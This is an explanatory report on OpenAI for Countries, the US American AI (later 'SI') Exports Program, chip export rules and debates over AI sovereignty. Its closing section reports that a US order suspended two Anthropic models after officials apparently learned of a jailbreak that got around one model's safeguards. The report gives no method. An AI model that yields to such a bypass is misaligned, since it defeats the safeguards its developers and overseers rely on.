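# American AI for other countries: OpenAI for Countries and the US AI exports program

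## What are the US government and American AI companies offering other countries?

OpenAI for Countries and the American AI Exports Program both offer American artificial intelligence (AI) to foreign governments. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced OpenAI for Countries on May 7, 2025. The US Department of Commerce runs the exports program, which the White House proposed in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. Since autumn 2026 the program's official name has been the American SI Exports Program ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence"). Together, the two offers cover chips, data centers, cloud services and AI models. Their sponsors present them as an alternative to Chinese technology and to the expense of building everything at home.

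A government that wants AI in its schools, hospitals and ministries can buy it from American companies, turn to Chinese ones, or pay to train its own model. Some Chinese companies, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, let anyone download their models. A government can also combine these options, for example by training a national model on American chips while its civil servants use ChatGPT.

Mixing is possible because an AI service has several layers, together called the AI stack: chips and the data centers that house them, data, models, security, and the applications people use. A country can control some layers and rent others. A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model without asking its maker. Companies such as OpenAI therefore guard the weights of their frontier models (the most capable ones at a given time) and sell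 access over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose maker publishes the file.

Sovereign AI means AI that a country controls itself, but sellers and buyers disagree about how much control that takes. In May 2025, Larry Ellison of Oracle said that a data center being launched in Abu Dhabi, which two American companies were to operate, set a new standard for "digital sovereignty". *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025), on the Emirati president's official site, mohamedbinzayed.ae, includes his remark.

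### OpenAI for Countries

The program grew out of Stargate, a plan for American data centers that OpenAI announced in January 2025 with President Trump, the software company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. OpenAI's *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025) puts the investment at $500 billion. The first campus is in Abilene, Texas. In its launch post for the new program, OpenAI (2025) wrote that many governments had since asked for Stargates of their own, and it offered them a partnership with five elements:

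- Data centers inside the partner country, which OpenAI would help to build and which would support "the sovereignty of a country's data".
- A customized ChatGPT for citizens, in the local language and suited to the local culture, mainly for health care, education and public services.
- Security and safety controls, including physical protection of the data centers, which OpenAI would keep developing as its models improved.
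- A national start-up fund, with money from the country and from OpenAI.
- Investment by the partner country in the wider Stargate project.

The last of these is a payment by the buyer, and OpenAI said openly that its purpose was to support continued American leadership in AI. OpenAI would work with the US government to decide where its technology could go, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI*. The government has strong control over this because the most advanced chips need an export license. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told Axios that the world would have to choose between "democratic AI" and an autocratic kind. He also said that the deals would differ by country. The first goal was 10 projects with individual countries or regions.

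Ten days after the launch, OpenAI published a short paper on security, which is its clearest statement of who controls the models. OpenAI keeps "explicit and continuous oversight" of everyone with access to its systems, intellectual property and models, and nobody gets access without its direct approval. A partner government can therefore host a data center running OpenAI's models and still have no right to the weights. OpenAI has a commercial reason for this, since it cannot recall the weights once someone has copied them. It also has a safety reason. OpenAI assesses its models for dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework, and it warns in the paper that the risks of some advanced models may be "incompatible with certain deployment environments". It therefore reviews each new model before deploying it, and a site with weaker protection against theft or insiders might not get the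 newest one.

The paper specifies no threshold for withholding a model and gives the host country no right of appeal. One of its three guiding principles is to maintain the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America, so the infrastructure in partner countries is meant to be less advanced.

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models and made them part of its country program. OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) recommends them to governments whose data cannot leave the country and who cannot use another company's cloud, since a ministry can run and alter these models on its own machines. The post also states the political aim of using good open-weight models to give "swing states" an incentive to build on American technology. These are the only models in OpenAI's offer that the buyer fully controls. OpenAI described them as its most capable open-weight models, but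 its most capable models overall stayed closed.

### Which countries have signed, and for what

By January 2026, OpenAI counted eleven partner countries, each described in its *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026). RTÉ's *OpenAI seeks to increase global AI use in everyday life* notes that each deal had a different structure. India followed in 2026, when OpenAI announced a partnership with the Indian conglomerate Tata. Constantin's *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (2026) reports on Chile's November agreement and mentions Malta's agreement in May.

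| Country | Data centers, as announced | Other parts of the agreement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | New capacity | Public-sector modernization, workforce training | OpenAI |
| Australia | A$7 billion campus in Sydney, which the company NEXTDC is to develop | Training for more than 1.5 million workers | OpenAI |
| Estonia | None | ChatGPT Edu in every secondary school | OpenAI |
| Germany | None; access through a cloud service of SAP and Delos | AI tools for government agencies | OpenAI |
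| Greece | None | AI in schools, teacher training, start-up accelerator | OpenAI |
| Ireland | None | Training for small businesses and founders | OpenAI |
| Italy | None | Technology and mentoring for start-ups | OpenAI |
| Norway | Stargate Norway | Research access for universities | OpenAI |
| South Korea | Stargate Korea, with Samsung and SK | Joint research with universities and national laboratories | OpenAI |
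| United Arab Emirates | Stargate UAE | Education and training, research on Arabic models | OpenAI |
| United Kingdom | An AI infrastructure project (Stargate UK) | Access for researchers and start-ups, school programs | OpenAI |
| India | 100 megawatts from Tata, possibly 1 gigawatt later | Business adoption, workforce training | OpenAI |
| Malta | None | Free ChatGPT Plus for citizens | Constantin |
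| Chile | None | Civil-servant training, help for start-ups | Constantin |

OpenAI passed its goal of 10 if every agreement counts. But it had framed the goal around infrastructure, and only six of the first eleven agreements included new data center capacity. The deals with Estonia and Malta supply little besides ChatGPT. In Greece, Ireland, Italy and Chile, the offer is mostly training and support for start-ups.

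Chile's agreement is the most limited. It is a non-binding memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the science ministry, and it commits neither side to invest or buy anything. The two will explore using AI for the ministry's paperwork, and a joint team will set the goals later. OpenAI announced the agreement, which is about training, with the backing of the American AI Exports Program, a US government program in which the company is an "anchor partner".

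The program's emphasis had already shifted by the start of 2026. George Osborne, a former British finance minister, took charge of it in December 2025, and a month later OpenAI added packages for education, health, job skills, cybersecurity, disaster response and start-ups. OpenAI argued that countries barely use what AI can already do, a gap it calls the "capability overhang". Among subscribers to the same ChatGPT plan, heavy users (at the 95th percentile) used seven times as much of the models' reasoning as the typical user. The gap between leading and lagging countries was threefold. OpenAI sells the packages meant to close these gaps, so a government might want its own figures before acting on OpenAI's. Jordan, Kazakhstan, Slovakia and Trinidad and Tobago joined the education program without being among the eleven partner countries, and OpenAI (2026) welcomed Singapore to it in May.

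### Stargate UAE and the other data centers

The deal with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) was the first under the program. It plans for a 1-gigawatt cluster of computers inside a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. G42, an Emirati AI company controlled by the country's national security adviser, builds the cluster. It also pays for the buildings, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE*. Nvidia, the leading American maker of AI chips, supplies the computing systems, and Cisco supplies network and security equipment. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the finished cluster.

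OpenAI was to be the first tenant, and Emirati agencies and companies could connect their own data to the models running at the site. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*, the site could also serve users within 2,000 miles, an area with up to half the world's population. In return, the UAE promised to invest in Stargate's American data centers and cut its AI ties with China, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

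The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Sources told Reuters that Emirati officials now intend to spread most of the campus across several sites, put some of it underground and add air defenses. The first phase was to go ahead with modifications, and its first 200 megawatts were still due in 2026. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned.

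OpenAI, though, had been expected to take a fifth of the campus but had not signed a lease by mid-September, the Wall Street Journal reported in *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). The two reports are compatible, because G42 is paying for the buildings and can keep building without a signed lease. OpenAI still signed further agreements in Abu Dhabi in November, covering energy, investment and public services, Lee (2026) reported in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*. Funds in the region were also reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, so the UAE may end up as OpenAI's landlord, customer and shareholder.

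OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* set out plans for a 230-megawatt data center at Narvik, in the Arctic, with a target of 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. Nscale, a British cloud company, would build it and own it in equal shares with Aker, a Norwegian industrial group. OpenAI would be one of the first customers but own none of it. OpenAI and Nscale then failed to agree on terms, and Microsoft took the capacity instead in April 2026 (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI now plans to use computers in Norway through Microsoft, from which it had already committed to buy $250 billion of cloud services. Under the new contract, Microsoft will rent about 30,000 Nvidia chips from 2027, according to ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*. Microsoft had already made a separate $6.2 billion commitment at the same site, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway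 Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). Norway is still getting a large data center, with Microsoft as its main customer.

OpenAI paused its British project, Stargate UK, in April 2026. The project was to start with up to 8,000 chips and might have grown to 31,000. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) quotes the company as waiting for "the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy". Bloomberg also connected the pause with OpenAI's efforts to rein in spending before selling shares to the public. The energy explanation is believable on its own, because the war had driven up prices. The National's *OpenAI puts UK Stargate project on hold over energy costs* (2026) cites a warning from the International Monetary Fund that Britain was especially exposed because it relies on gas-fired power. In October, Microsoft also gave up its plans to use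 another Nscale data center, the country's largest, over concerns about power supply, according to Collins (2026), in *Microsoft ditches residency plans at UK's largest data center*.

The remaining sites are harder to judge. In January 2026 OpenAI still described the capacity in Argentina, Australia and South Korea as something to come, and the 100 megawatts for India, announced later, is a starting figure. Osborne has also courted Canada as a location for data centers.

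### Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia

Other American companies sell different parts of the AI stack. Anthropic does not publish the weights of its Claude models, and many customers use them through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Its early agreements with governments, a memorandum with Britain in February 2025 and a trial for teachers in Iceland that November, were about use and research. Google can install its Gemini models on servers in a customer's own building, even with no internet connection, which suits a defense ministry better than a public cloud does. Microsoft sells cloud services from data centers around the world. In June 2025 it brought together several "sovereign" versions for Europe, including clouds that French and German companies run with Microsoft's technology. One of these is Delos, which appears in OpenAI's German agreement. Nvidia earns money whichever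 model a country prefers. It supplies chips for OpenAI's sites and for companies that train national models, and it publishes open-weight models of its own. It is therefore willing to supply a government that wants to build AI at home, while OpenAI would rather sell that government access to a finished model.

### The export chapter of the AI Action Plan

The US government adopted the same goal on July 23, 2025, when the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*. The last of the plan's three parts, on diplomacy and security, opens with a chapter on exporting American AI to allies and partners. The White House argues that the United States leads in data centers, computing hardware and models, and that other countries want all of these. If American companies do not meet this demand, it says, those countries will turn to America's rivals, which it calls an "unforced error", and allies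 will depend on an adversary's technology. It therefore wants the United States to sell the whole AI stack, from hardware to applications and standards, to every country willing to join what the plan calls America's AI alliance.

The plan mainly recommends that the Commerce Department set up a program to collect proposals from groups of companies for full-stack export packages, which cover every layer of AI technology for a foreign buyer. Once Commerce has chosen among the proposals, other agencies should help close the deals. These agencies include the State Department, the Export-Import Bank, which finances American exports, and the US International Development Finance Corporation, which invests in projects abroad. Each deal would have to meet security requirements and standards that the US government approves. The plan also encourages open-weight models, which can spread without any deal,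 partly because they could become worldwide standards.

The argument assumes that demand goes unmet because of American reluctance to sell. That was a fair description of early 2025, when a rule issued in January by the outgoing Biden administration would have capped exports of advanced chips to most countries. The Commerce Department dropped the rule in May. The UAE is the best evidence for the White House's view, since it gave up AI ties with China to get American chips. Norway and Britain support that view less well. The US government was not blocking the projects there, which ran into problems with contract terms, electricity prices and the tenant's own finances. In Norway another American company took the capacity, so no foreign rival gained from OpenAI's withdrawal. Government loans might help with such problems, but permission to export does not.

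The White House also treats dependence as a danger only when the supplier is an adversary. A buyer may worry about depending on any foreign supplier, including an American one that approves all access to its models. President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the program in Executive Order 14320, which he issued the day the plan came out.

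## How does the US government's export program work?

Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025), gave the Department of Commerce 90 days to set up the American AI Exports Program. The order's stated aims are to extend American leadership in AI and to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. Consortia of companies put together full-stack packages. Commerce decides which packages serve the national interest, and American diplomats then offer these to foreign governments and companies. Buyers sign contracts with the companies, not with the US government.

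### What the order requires

A package must cover all five layers of the AI stack. The hardware layer includes chips, storage, cloud services and networks, and the data layer consists of systems for preparing and labeling data. Each consortium must also name the countries or regions it wants to sell to, explain who would build, own and run the data centers, and list the federal help it wants. Every export must comply with US export controls.

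Much of the federal help is financial. The order contains no new money, but it directs agencies that already finance American business abroad to use their existing tools for the selected packages:

- Direct loans, and guarantees under which the US government repays a lender if the borrower cannot.
- Equity investment and co-financing, in which an agency puts in money alongside private investors.
- Political risk insurance, which covers losses from events such as a foreign government seizing a data center.
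- Feasibility studies and technical assistance.

This could matter a good deal to a poorer country that wants a data center and cannot pay for it up front.

The secretary of state coordinates the financing. The secretary must also look for foreign regulations that put American products at a disadvantage and help partner countries create rules that suit American AI. When a government shows interest in a package, American diplomats may therefore also want to discuss its data and technology laws.

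### The call for proposals

The first call for package proposals opened on April 1, 2026, more than eight months after the order, and closed on June 30. Think tanks were still sending Commerce comments on the program in November 2025, and Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) describes the rollout as delayed and sometimes confused.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) describes two kinds of consortium. A pre-set consortium is a standing team that can supply all five layers, though a buyer can take just part of what it offers. It does not need a buyer when it applies. An on-demand consortium forms around one deal and supplies only the layers that deal requires. The first round was open only to pre-set consortia.

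The eligibility rules are in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), which comes from the part of Commerce that promotes exports. Every consortium needs one lead company, the anchor member, which submits the proposal and deals with the government. It must be an American company with its main place of business in the United States and experience of selling abroad. The American subsidiary of a foreign company does not qualify. In each layer, the company that supplies the largest share by value must belong to the consortium. A company can join several consortia at once. Beyond that, the rules differ by layer:

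| Layer | Rule for a standard package |
|---|---|
| Hardware, cloud and networks | Commerce presumes that there is enough US content if at least 51% of the hardware's value comes from the United States |
| Data systems | No member from a country of concern |
| AI models | The model's owner must be at least 51% owned and controlled by Americans, with an exception for open-weight models |
| Security | No member from a country of concern |
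| Applications | No member from a country of concern |

The 51% figure for hardware is only a presumption. Meeting it does not guarantee approval, and a package that falls short can still succeed if Commerce finds that it serves the national interest. The calculation depends on where the hardware is made, so an American company's chip may add little US content if a foreign factory makes it.

The 51% requirement is firm for models, unless they are open-weight. A foreign company's open-weight model can go into a package if a majority-American company deploys it, connects it to the other systems, fine-tunes it (trains it further for a particular use), secures it and supports it. The International Trade Administration does not explain this exception, but a likely reason is that a company that has published its weights no longer controls how other people run the model, so the American company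 can take charge of the work that matters for security.

A US defense law defines the "countries of concern", which include China. Companies based in one of these countries, or majority-owned from there, cannot be members, subcontractors or local partners. Their open-weight models cannot go into a package, no matter who deploys them. The position on hardware is less clear, but a consortium has to disclose any hardware from such a company, which suggests that a few Chinese parts in a server would not automatically disqualify a package.

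Companies from other countries can join a standard package, for example to supply security software or applications, but they normally cannot be the main hardware supplier or provide a closed model. The Commerce Department can make an exception for a foreign company it accepts as a National Champion Enterprise. The consortium has to ask for this in its proposal and explain why the company's role would advance the US national interest. Commerce then decides case by case, after consulting the Departments of State, War and Energy and the White House science office. The exception applies only to packages for the company's home country, and the anchor member still has to be American.

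### Example: a Thai model in an American package

Suppose Thailand wants a package in which a Thai company supplies the AI model and American companies supply most of the rest. The Thai company keeps the model's weights secret and has no American owners, so the model fails the ownership rule. An American anchor member would have to ask Commerce to accept the company as a National Champion Enterprise. If Commerce agreed, Thailand could get the Thai model along with any federal support the package received.

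The Thai company then wants to sell the same package in Malaysia through the program. It cannot, because it is a National Champion Enterprise only in Thailand. The consortium could offer Malaysia an American model instead. Or the Thai company could publish its model's weights and let an American company deploy, fine-tune and support the model, since the open-weight exception has no home-country limit. But the Thai company would then give away its main product, and the American company would earn the money for running it. The Thai company could also sell its closed model in Malaysia without the program's help.

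Finally, Thailand decides it would prefer an open-weight model from DeepSeek, the Chinese company. The package cannot include it. The ban on countries of concern still applies under the National Champion exception, even if an American company does the work. The ban covers only what goes into the package, though, so the call for proposals does not stop a Thai ministry from downloading the same model and running it separately.

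A Thai model built by further training a Chinese one is a harder case. The ban covers open-weight models "developed by" companies from a country of concern, and the call does not define how much further work is needed for a Chinese model to count as Thai. A government that wants to keep an American package as an option would be wise to settle this with Commerce before its national laboratory chooses a base model.

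### What designation brings

Designation puts a package on the government's "menu" and entitles it to at least one of four kinds of support, when American officials think that this is in the US interest:

1. Introductions to foreign officials, and advocacy for particular projects.
2. A place at the program's events.
3. Priority in the review of export license applications for a deal.
4. Priority in referrals to federal lenders and insurers.

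None of this guarantees a license, a loan, insurance or a customer. Each lender applies its own standards, and an application with priority is reviewed sooner but has to meet the same requirements. The government can also support a competing consortium or an American company outside the program.

Faster licensing may be the program's most useful benefit, because shipments of advanced chips can depend on a license. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* added a license requirement for advanced chips going to Thailand, Malaysia and three other countries, with an exemption for American companies that meet reporting rules. The bureau is part of the Commerce Department, which therefore both requires the license and offers the faster review.

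### The first 33 packages

Commerce received 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026). It had planned to check each application within 14 business days and decide within another 60 days. On that schedule, even a complete application that arrived on the last day would have had an answer by late September. Commerce announced its first 33 designations on November 16. More may follow, since there is no cap and an unsuccessful consortium can revise its proposal and apply again.

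By then the program had been renamed. The office that receives proposals was called the National AI Center in April, but by early October it was the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026). The November chip rule also refers to "Super Intelligence (SI) semiconductors", though the published executive order still has "AI" in its title. AI researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, but Commerce applies its new term to the same five layers as before, including cloud storage and data labeling.

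Nineteen companies lead the 33 consortia, so some lead more than one. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026) lists Microsoft, IBM, the security company Palo Alto Networks and the data company Snowflake among them. Armada (2026), which markets itself as a "Sovereign SI Infrastructure" company, announced that it was a "priority team leader". OpenAI is also an "anchor partner", as its agreement with Chile showed.

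Salesforce, which sells business software, has one of the packages. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes the package as running on Hyperforce, Salesforce's own cloud platform, with another product, Informatica, managing the data. The AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for the user, run on models from Salesforce or other companies. A full-stack package need not include a new data center, because cloud services count toward the hardware layer and Commerce has said it will interpret the layers broadly. Salesforce's package may be enough for a ministry that wants software for handling citizens' requests, but a government that wants its own computing capacity would need a different one.

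The consortia did not need buyers to get their packages listed, so a listed package has not necessarily been sold. The largest deal that Commerce announced in the following days was with the government of Qatar, and it allows exports of American chips worth tens of billions of dollars, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). That deal is an agreement between governments to permit exports, so it does not show that anyone has bought one of the 33 packages.

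### Does the program add anything?

Commerce makes an economic and a strategic case for the program. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals for American AI Exports* (2026), William Kimmitt, the under secretary for international trade, said the program would support American jobs and help build the world's AI infrastructure on American "technology, standards, and values". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said it would open markets for American companies. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, also supports the program, calling it a strong opportunity for the United States to cement its lead over China in *American AI Exports Program* (2025).

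Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and his co-author Tawil share the program's goal but doubt its design. Winter-Levy had already published recommendations in the Institute for Progress' *America's AI Exports Program* (2026). Shortly before the June deadline, the two argued in Just Security's *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the program might mostly be credited with deals that American companies would have made anyway. They want Commerce to test for additionality, meaning whether federal support changes the outcome. Their main example is the first project marketed under the program, a data center in South Korea, a close ally with a strong technology industry where American suppliers were already doing business.

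They blame the call for proposals, which names no priority countries and leaves companies to choose their own markets. It also does not define the "national interest", and it explains its four selection factors in fewer than 70 words. They also think pre-set consortia disadvantage small companies, which may have the product one market needs but lack partners for the other four layers.

The criticism of the selection process goes a little too far. Every applicant has to identify its foreign competitors in the target market. The call also favors markets with proven demand where American involvement could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and that of a country of concern. That is close to a test of additionality. But it is only a preference, and Commerce can designate a package for any market. Much of the evidence also comes from companies that want to be chosen.

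The list of winners gives the critics some support. Microsoft and IBM are already well known to most governments, and Salesforce says its technology supports government work in more than 30 countries. However, a designation costs taxpayers little. The larger risk of waste comes later, if a federal lender finances a project that private banks would have financed. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, recommended in December 2025 that public money go only to strategically important exports that the private market would not deliver. Whether the program meets that standard will depend on the individual loans.

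The government's involvement might even put some buyers off. Winter-Levy and Tawil point to France, which chose Microsoft's cloud for its national health data, then switched to a French supplier after years of controversy over whether the US government could get access to the data. The Microsoft project had no US government branding, so a package that American diplomats present as a tool of American leadership could be even harder for a wary government to defend at home.

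The second application round, which was due to open on November 30, may answer part of the criticism. Stan reports that it is for on-demand consortia, so a company can apply with a single deal and without the full stack. Winter-Levy and Tawil had recommended putting more weight on such deals and suggested that Commerce ask each company which obstacle is blocking its sale and why a federal tool would remove it. The program can help if the obstacle is a slow license or a missing loan guarantee, but an ambassador's introduction will not do much if the obstacle is the price of electricity, as with Stargate UK.

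In rare cases, they would have the government go further. American officials would write down what a foreign partner needs, American companies would compete to supply it, and the partner would choose among them. This would give buyers more say than a menu that companies have written in advance. It would still face two problems that Winter-Levy and Tawil see in any program of this kind. Deals that need government support to go ahead are also the most likely to fail commercially, and the countries where China is a serious competitor are the ones that most want to avoid choosing a side.

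## How much independence does a country that buys American AI keep?

A country that buys American AI depends on the US government as well as on the seller. The Commerce Department, which promotes American chips abroad through its exports program, also decides which foreign buyers may have the most advanced ones. In June 2026, it used its export powers to stop foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, with no exception for allies.

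### Who may buy the chips

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, would have created a worldwide licensing system. It sorted countries into tiers. Close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, China and other countries under a US arms embargo could buy next to none, and most of the rest faced caps. The rule also put controls on the weights of some AI models. Chip companies and partner governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster. The administration promised a replacement but left its contents unclear for the next year and a half.

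Meanwhile, the U.S. Department of Commerce decided on large chip sales to the Gulf one at a time. In November 2025 it allowed G42, the Emirati company behind Stargate UAE, and Humain, a Saudi AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. G42's approval came about six months after Stargate UAE was announced. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made both approvals conditional on security and reporting requirements.

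Qatar's deal of November 23, 2026, is much larger. The U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to authorize up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, but only 100,000 of them are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company. The other 200,000 are for data centers in Qatar that American companies operate. The conditions cover physical security, remote access and checks on customers' identities, and the department will keep monitoring compliance. It also linked the deal to an economic partnership from May 2025 that includes Qatari investment in the United States. A rich buyer can therefore get good terms by bargaining individually, but it has no general rule to rely on, and American companies may run most of the computing power on its soil.

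### The rule of November 2026

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the Diffusion Rule with a narrower rule on November 19, 2026. The new rule adds no license requirement for ordinary purchases by most countries, but it limits what data centers anywhere can rent to Chinese companies.

Until then, a Chinese company that could not import advanced American chips could rent them in another country. The bureau had decided in 2009 that selling computing power over the internet was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). An exporter now needs a license if it knows that a data center will provide "significant" computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million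 units of total processing performance, a measure of chips' computing power in US export law. About 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 design, would reach it, as would a smaller number of newer chips. Data centers that work as one system count together. The bureau reviews applications case by case, and it exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

The export control still applies to the chips after they are sold. According to Morrison Foerster, a data center that starts serving a Chinese customer above the threshold needs a license even if its owner had no part in the original purchase. Data centers that were already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. So a country can own a data center and every chip in it and still need American permission to serve some customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns that governments that tolerate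 evasion risk import restrictions or a lower status under US export law.

The rule also requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher than normal risk that someone will divert them. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports suggesting that some of the chips in $12 billion of deals between Nvidia and a company called Megaspeed may have gone to China. The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. Singapore is on the list even though it joined OpenAI's education program as recently as May. Its government is reviewing the new controls, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

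A country could not easily gain independence by designing its own chips. If the country needs a license, the rule gives its designers fewer ways to show a foreign factory that their advanced chips fall outside the strictest controls.

Buyers had little chance to prepare, because the rule took effect without the usual public comment period beforehand. Comments are instead open until January 19, 2027. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that he had never seen the bureau issue a rule it had not written itself. A country on good terms with the Commerce Department's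 export promoters may therefore still be surprised by officials elsewhere in Washington.

### Example: two cloud companies in Brazil

Suppose a cloud company owned by Brazilian investors wants to put 5,000 advanced Nvidia chips into a new data center near São Paulo. The exporter needs a license to ship the chips, so the company has to arrange its loans and electricity without knowing when, or whether, the chips will arrive. If the project is part of a package in the American AI Exports Program, the license application may get priority, but approval isn't guaranteed.

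The second company is the Brazilian subsidiary of an American cloud provider. Its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, so the exporter needs no license as long as it files the required reports. The subsidiary can therefore open its data center sooner and sign up the hospitals and banks that both companies wanted as customers.

The American subsidiary then offers to sell 1,000 of its chips to its Brazilian rival. That sale also needs a license, because the requirement covers transfers within Brazil. Any company, including the exempt subsidiary, needs a license to rent computing power above the threshold to a Chinese company.

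The US government has a security reason to treat American-owned and local cloud companies differently, since it can hold an American parent company to account more easily than a foreign one. But this gives American-owned companies an advantage in five countries, some of which want a cloud industry of their own. Brazil would get the computing power sooner if American companies owned it.

### What the White House means by sovereignty

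At the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios argued for accepting this kind of dependence. By his definition, a country has real AI sovereignty when it owns "best-in-class technology", uses it to help its own people and decides its own future. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) summarizes his advice that governments should seek "strategic autonomy" and adopt AI quickly, rather than aim for full self-sufficiency.

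Kratsios said that developing countries are falling behind richer ones in using AI and should put it to work in health care, education, energy, agriculture and public services. His main argument was that a country that spends years building its own technology goes without those benefits in the meantime. With American technology, he argued, it can build on the best available systems and keep sensitive data within its borders. He also announced a corps of technical volunteers within the Peace Corps and a new fund at the World Bank to help countries adopt AI. He said the United States was not pursuing "vendor-lock-in", according to MLex's *US OSTP head promotes US tech adoption at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

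Independent researchers agree with him about self-sufficiency. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) draws on a joint report with the Centre for European Policy Studies, which found that most countries cannot realistically control the whole AI stack. It proposes "managed interdependence" instead, in which a government lists its dependencies, reduces those it can, buys from several suppliers and insists on systems that work together. Under this approach, a country can buy American chips and models, but not buy everything from one American consortium and have no alternative.

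### What Chavez thinks is missing

In *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft*, Pablo Chavez (2026), a technology policy specialist who has worked for Google and Microsoft, criticizes the White House's idea of sovereignty. He argues that Washington is offering control at deployment. The buyer decides how to set up an AI system and which rules govern its use, but the chips, frontier models and cloud technology underneath remain American or under American control. He accepts that this will be enough for some countries, but argues that it leaves out what matters most to those that want sovereignty as protection against changes in American policy.

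The White House has not guaranteed uninterrupted access to the best American technology. Nor has it offered exit rights, which would let a country move to another supplier or keep its systems running if American policy changed. Companies mentioned the risk of interruption when the Commerce Department asked for comments on the exports program, but the support the department later offered includes no guarantee of continued supply.

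Chavez also raises a legal concern. Kratsios's assurance about keeping data at home addresses where the data is stored, but the CLOUD Act, an American law, lets US authorities compel a provider under US jurisdiction to disclose records in its "possession, custody, or control" wherever they are stored. A customer can limit what the provider can hand over by encrypting its files and holding the keys, but this works better for storage than for AI because a model normally needs readable text to answer a question. Chavez considers a domestic operator the strongest protection for the most sensitive work.

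By his count, there were roughly 40 government-backed sovereign AI projects in about 30 countries in 2024, and nearly 130 in more than 50 countries by January 2026. He attributes much of the growth to unease about US policy. The figures are only partial evidence for this, because governments also start such projects to create jobs or serve their own languages. The projects include computing centers as well as models, and some run on American chips. The growth suggests that many governments want more control, but the count doesn't measure how much they have gained.

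Chavez thinks some demands for sovereignty are unreasonable, and he writes that some European purchasing rules work as trade barriers against foreign companies. He recommends that American packages state clearly when the United States may suspend service and give buyers a practical right to leave. Buyers would value such terms because they would limit Washington's freedom of action somewhat.

### The shutdown of June 2026

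Chavez's warning about access came true four months later. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic launched two models, Claude Fable 5 and the more restricted Claude Mythos 5. On June 12, it received an order under export control law to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

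The order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which the technique uncovered a few minor, already known software flaws. It said other public models could find them too, and objected that this did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

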